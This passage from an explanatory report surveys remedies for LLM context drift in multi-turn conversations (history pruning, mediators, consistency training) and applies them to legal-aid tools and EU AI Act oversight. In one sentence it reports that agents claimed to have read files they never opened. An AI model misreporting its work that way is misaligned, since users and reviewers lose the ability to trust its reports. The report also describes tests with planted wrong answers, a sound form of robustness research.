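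*In With the Old* (2026) proposes ways to combine guided interviews with language models, starting from LawHelp Interactive, a website where people without lawyers answer questions to produce legal documents. One idea is to add a help button where users must describe what happened in their own words. The button opens a chat that helps them write a good statement, then returns them to the interview. A bolder idea is to replace the form with a conversation in which the model follows the interview's logic and collects the facts it requires.

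The second design, in which a model follows a script, would feel more natural but make it less certain that every question gets asked. In the help-button version, ordinary software controls which questions appear. A model following a script could skip a question or assume the answer, unless the software is set not to finish until every required field has a value. *In With the Old* presents these ideas as a thought experiment, so no trial results support them yet.

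### Restating the facts and clearing old replies

Even when a conversation contains every fact, context drift can keep the model from using them all. The simplest remedy is to repeat the user's facts. *SeDT* (2026) describes two versions, one that restates everything once before the final answer and one that repeats a growing list at every turn. The second adds far more text in a long conversation. With 30 user messages of equal length, it adds 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 for restating them once.

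Repetition leaves the model's earlier replies in place, including any wrong deadline it has already given. Another remedy is to remove those replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared full histories of real conversations with shortened ones, including a version that kept only the user's messages, and found that answers were often about as good with much less history. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting earlier replies raised the accuracy of all six models on questions about videos by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

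In the replays by Li and colleagues, blanking all earlier replies fixed many failed conversations but made some successful ones fail. They recommend removing only the harmful replies, but they could identify those only by rerunning each conversation and scoring the result. Scoring requires the right answer, which a chatbot in use doesn't have.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) introduces a more careful method. Before the assistant replies, a separate model reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with that description and lists what was right and wrong. If it finds a serious problem, the software replaces the old conversation with the description and the work that passed the check.

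The method raised GPT-5 mini's score from 15.8% to 64.4% on programming tasks whose details arrived over several messages. The researchers had selected hard cases, so the gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. These tasks also suit the method because the user's messages contain everything the model needs.

The method did not help when the assistant used tools. In a test based on telecom customer service, deleting all the assistant's earlier messages reduced success to 0%, because those messages held the only record of what the tools had returned. The more careful method scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full history, though that gap could be due to chance. Similarly, if an agent has looked up a court's docket, clearing its messages could erase the date of the judgment. Software for legal work would have to store such facts separately before clearing any messages.

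When the model that wrote the description could see the assistant's replies, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem, so the software had to withhold them. A summary of a legal conversation could go wrong in the same way, recording a 30-day deadline as an established fact when only the chatbot had mentioned it.

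*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes a mediator, a model that rewrites the user's scattered messages as explicit instructions for the assistant. In its experiments, performance dropped less over long conversations with a mediator. But the mediator can also leave out a condition, so a legal tool should show the user the rewritten instructions before it answers.

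### Training a model to ignore its own guesses

These methods add work to every conversation. Developers could instead train the model to be less affected by the conversation's history. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen3-8B. One stayed fixed and was given each mathematics problem as a single complete question. The other received the same problem spread over a conversation, along with its own premature replies. Training brought the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer it wrote closer to the first copy's, by reducing the KL divergence between them (the measure D from the theory of drift).

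| Method | Accuracy on split-up mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 65.9% |
| Prompt to wait until the information is complete | 67.0% |
| Prompt to reset before answering | 72.8% |
| Training | 82.5% |
| No remedy, complete problem in one message | 90.2% |

Training recovered about two-thirds of the loss, and the better prompt recovered a little over a quarter. The average score on five other kinds of task rose from 36.9 to 49.8, even though the training used only mathematics.

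The trained model was also less affected by planted errors. When Lin and colleagues added a wrong solution to a complete problem, as if the assistant had written it earlier, the original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%. When the wrong answer came as a hint from the user, the trained model scored 88.3% and the original scored 63.1%. This is useful when a litigant is mistaken, but a legal assistant must still accept a user's correction of a date.

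The training doesn't teach a model to ask for missing facts, such as who the opponent is, because it concerns only the final answer after the user has supplied everything. It also can't make that answer better than the one the model gives to a complete question, so a model that doesn't know about the 28-day limit will omit it more consistently. Only someone with access to a model's parameters can train it this way, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply the remedy themselves.

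### Showing what is unknown, and handing over

An answer written as a paragraph hides the difference between a condition the system checked and one it never considered. An interface could list the conditions separately. For the woman in the first section, on June 15, the list might include these entries:

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government is not a party | Checked | The user's answer |
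| The motion to alter the judgment was on time | Failed | Due March 30, filed April 15 |
| The judge could extend the time for that motion | Failed | Civil Rule 6(b)(2) |
| The local court of appeals accepts a motion filed under such an extension | Unknown | Courts disagree |
| The court can reopen the time to appeal | Unchecked | Needs the date she received notice |

The user can resolve an "unchecked" condition by finding a date, whereas an "unknown" one needs a lawyer. A rule engine can produce a list of these statuses because it tracks each condition. A language model can write one too, but its "checked" labels may be no more reliable than the rest of its answer, just as agents claimed to have read files they never opened. The software should therefore set each status from a record of the steps actually taken.

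The benefit of such a display is still mostly untested. The closest evidence is the Los Angeles study of default judgments, where an assistant that checked each requirement made law students faster and more accurate. But the students had training and a clear duty to review each case, while a frightened tenant might read only the first line. Even experts may not always act on what a system shows them, as with the physicians who ignored valuable advice from GPT-5.4. A useful trial would randomly assign users to see either a paragraph or a list of conditions, then record how many looked up the missing date or sought help.

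*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that existing systems that combine language models with solvers check decisions or rules, but not whether the explanation a government agency sends to an applicant meets legal requirements. A letter can correctly refuse an application but omit the condition the applicant failed, so the applicant doesn't know what to challenge.

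Some answers should go to a person for review. LawHelp Interactive already lets a legal aid lawyer review and edit a user's answers before they go into a document. In Aethis's trial of its rule engine for UK immigration cases, the software prepares an assessment and a solicitor makes the decision. Simpson and colleagues report that each result includes the rules the software applied and quotations from the underlying law. The solicitor can check these, but the software sometimes has to match a rule to its source by similarity and can pick the wrong clause.

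A hand-off works only if the reviewer has time to do more than approve. The agreement rule in the CaseHOLD experiment raised needless reviews from 30 to 127 per 1,000 questions, and an office that adds no staff may end up with quicker, worse reviews. It helps to send the reviewer the specific condition that is unknown or in dispute, along with the user's original words, so that the reviewer doesn't rely on the model's summary.

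### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates some of these design choices. Point 7 of its Annex III classifies certain uses of AI in migration, asylum, visa and residence matters as high-risk when the system is used by or on behalf of a public authority. According to Simpson and colleagues, such systems need a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), a risk management system and human oversight. Coverage depends on what a tool does and who uses it, so a chatbot that an applicant consults privately wouldn't fall under point 7. Simpson and colleagues argue that a model that can change without notice is incompatible with the checks that laws like this one require, while an authority can certify a fixed set of rules once and test it again after each revision. They sell such rule sets, but they did observe the problem in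 their own tests, where a model's accuracy changed between March and April 2026 although its name stayed the same. An authority that uses a language model directly would need to keep to one version if the provider allows it, or otherwise rerun its test cases regularly.
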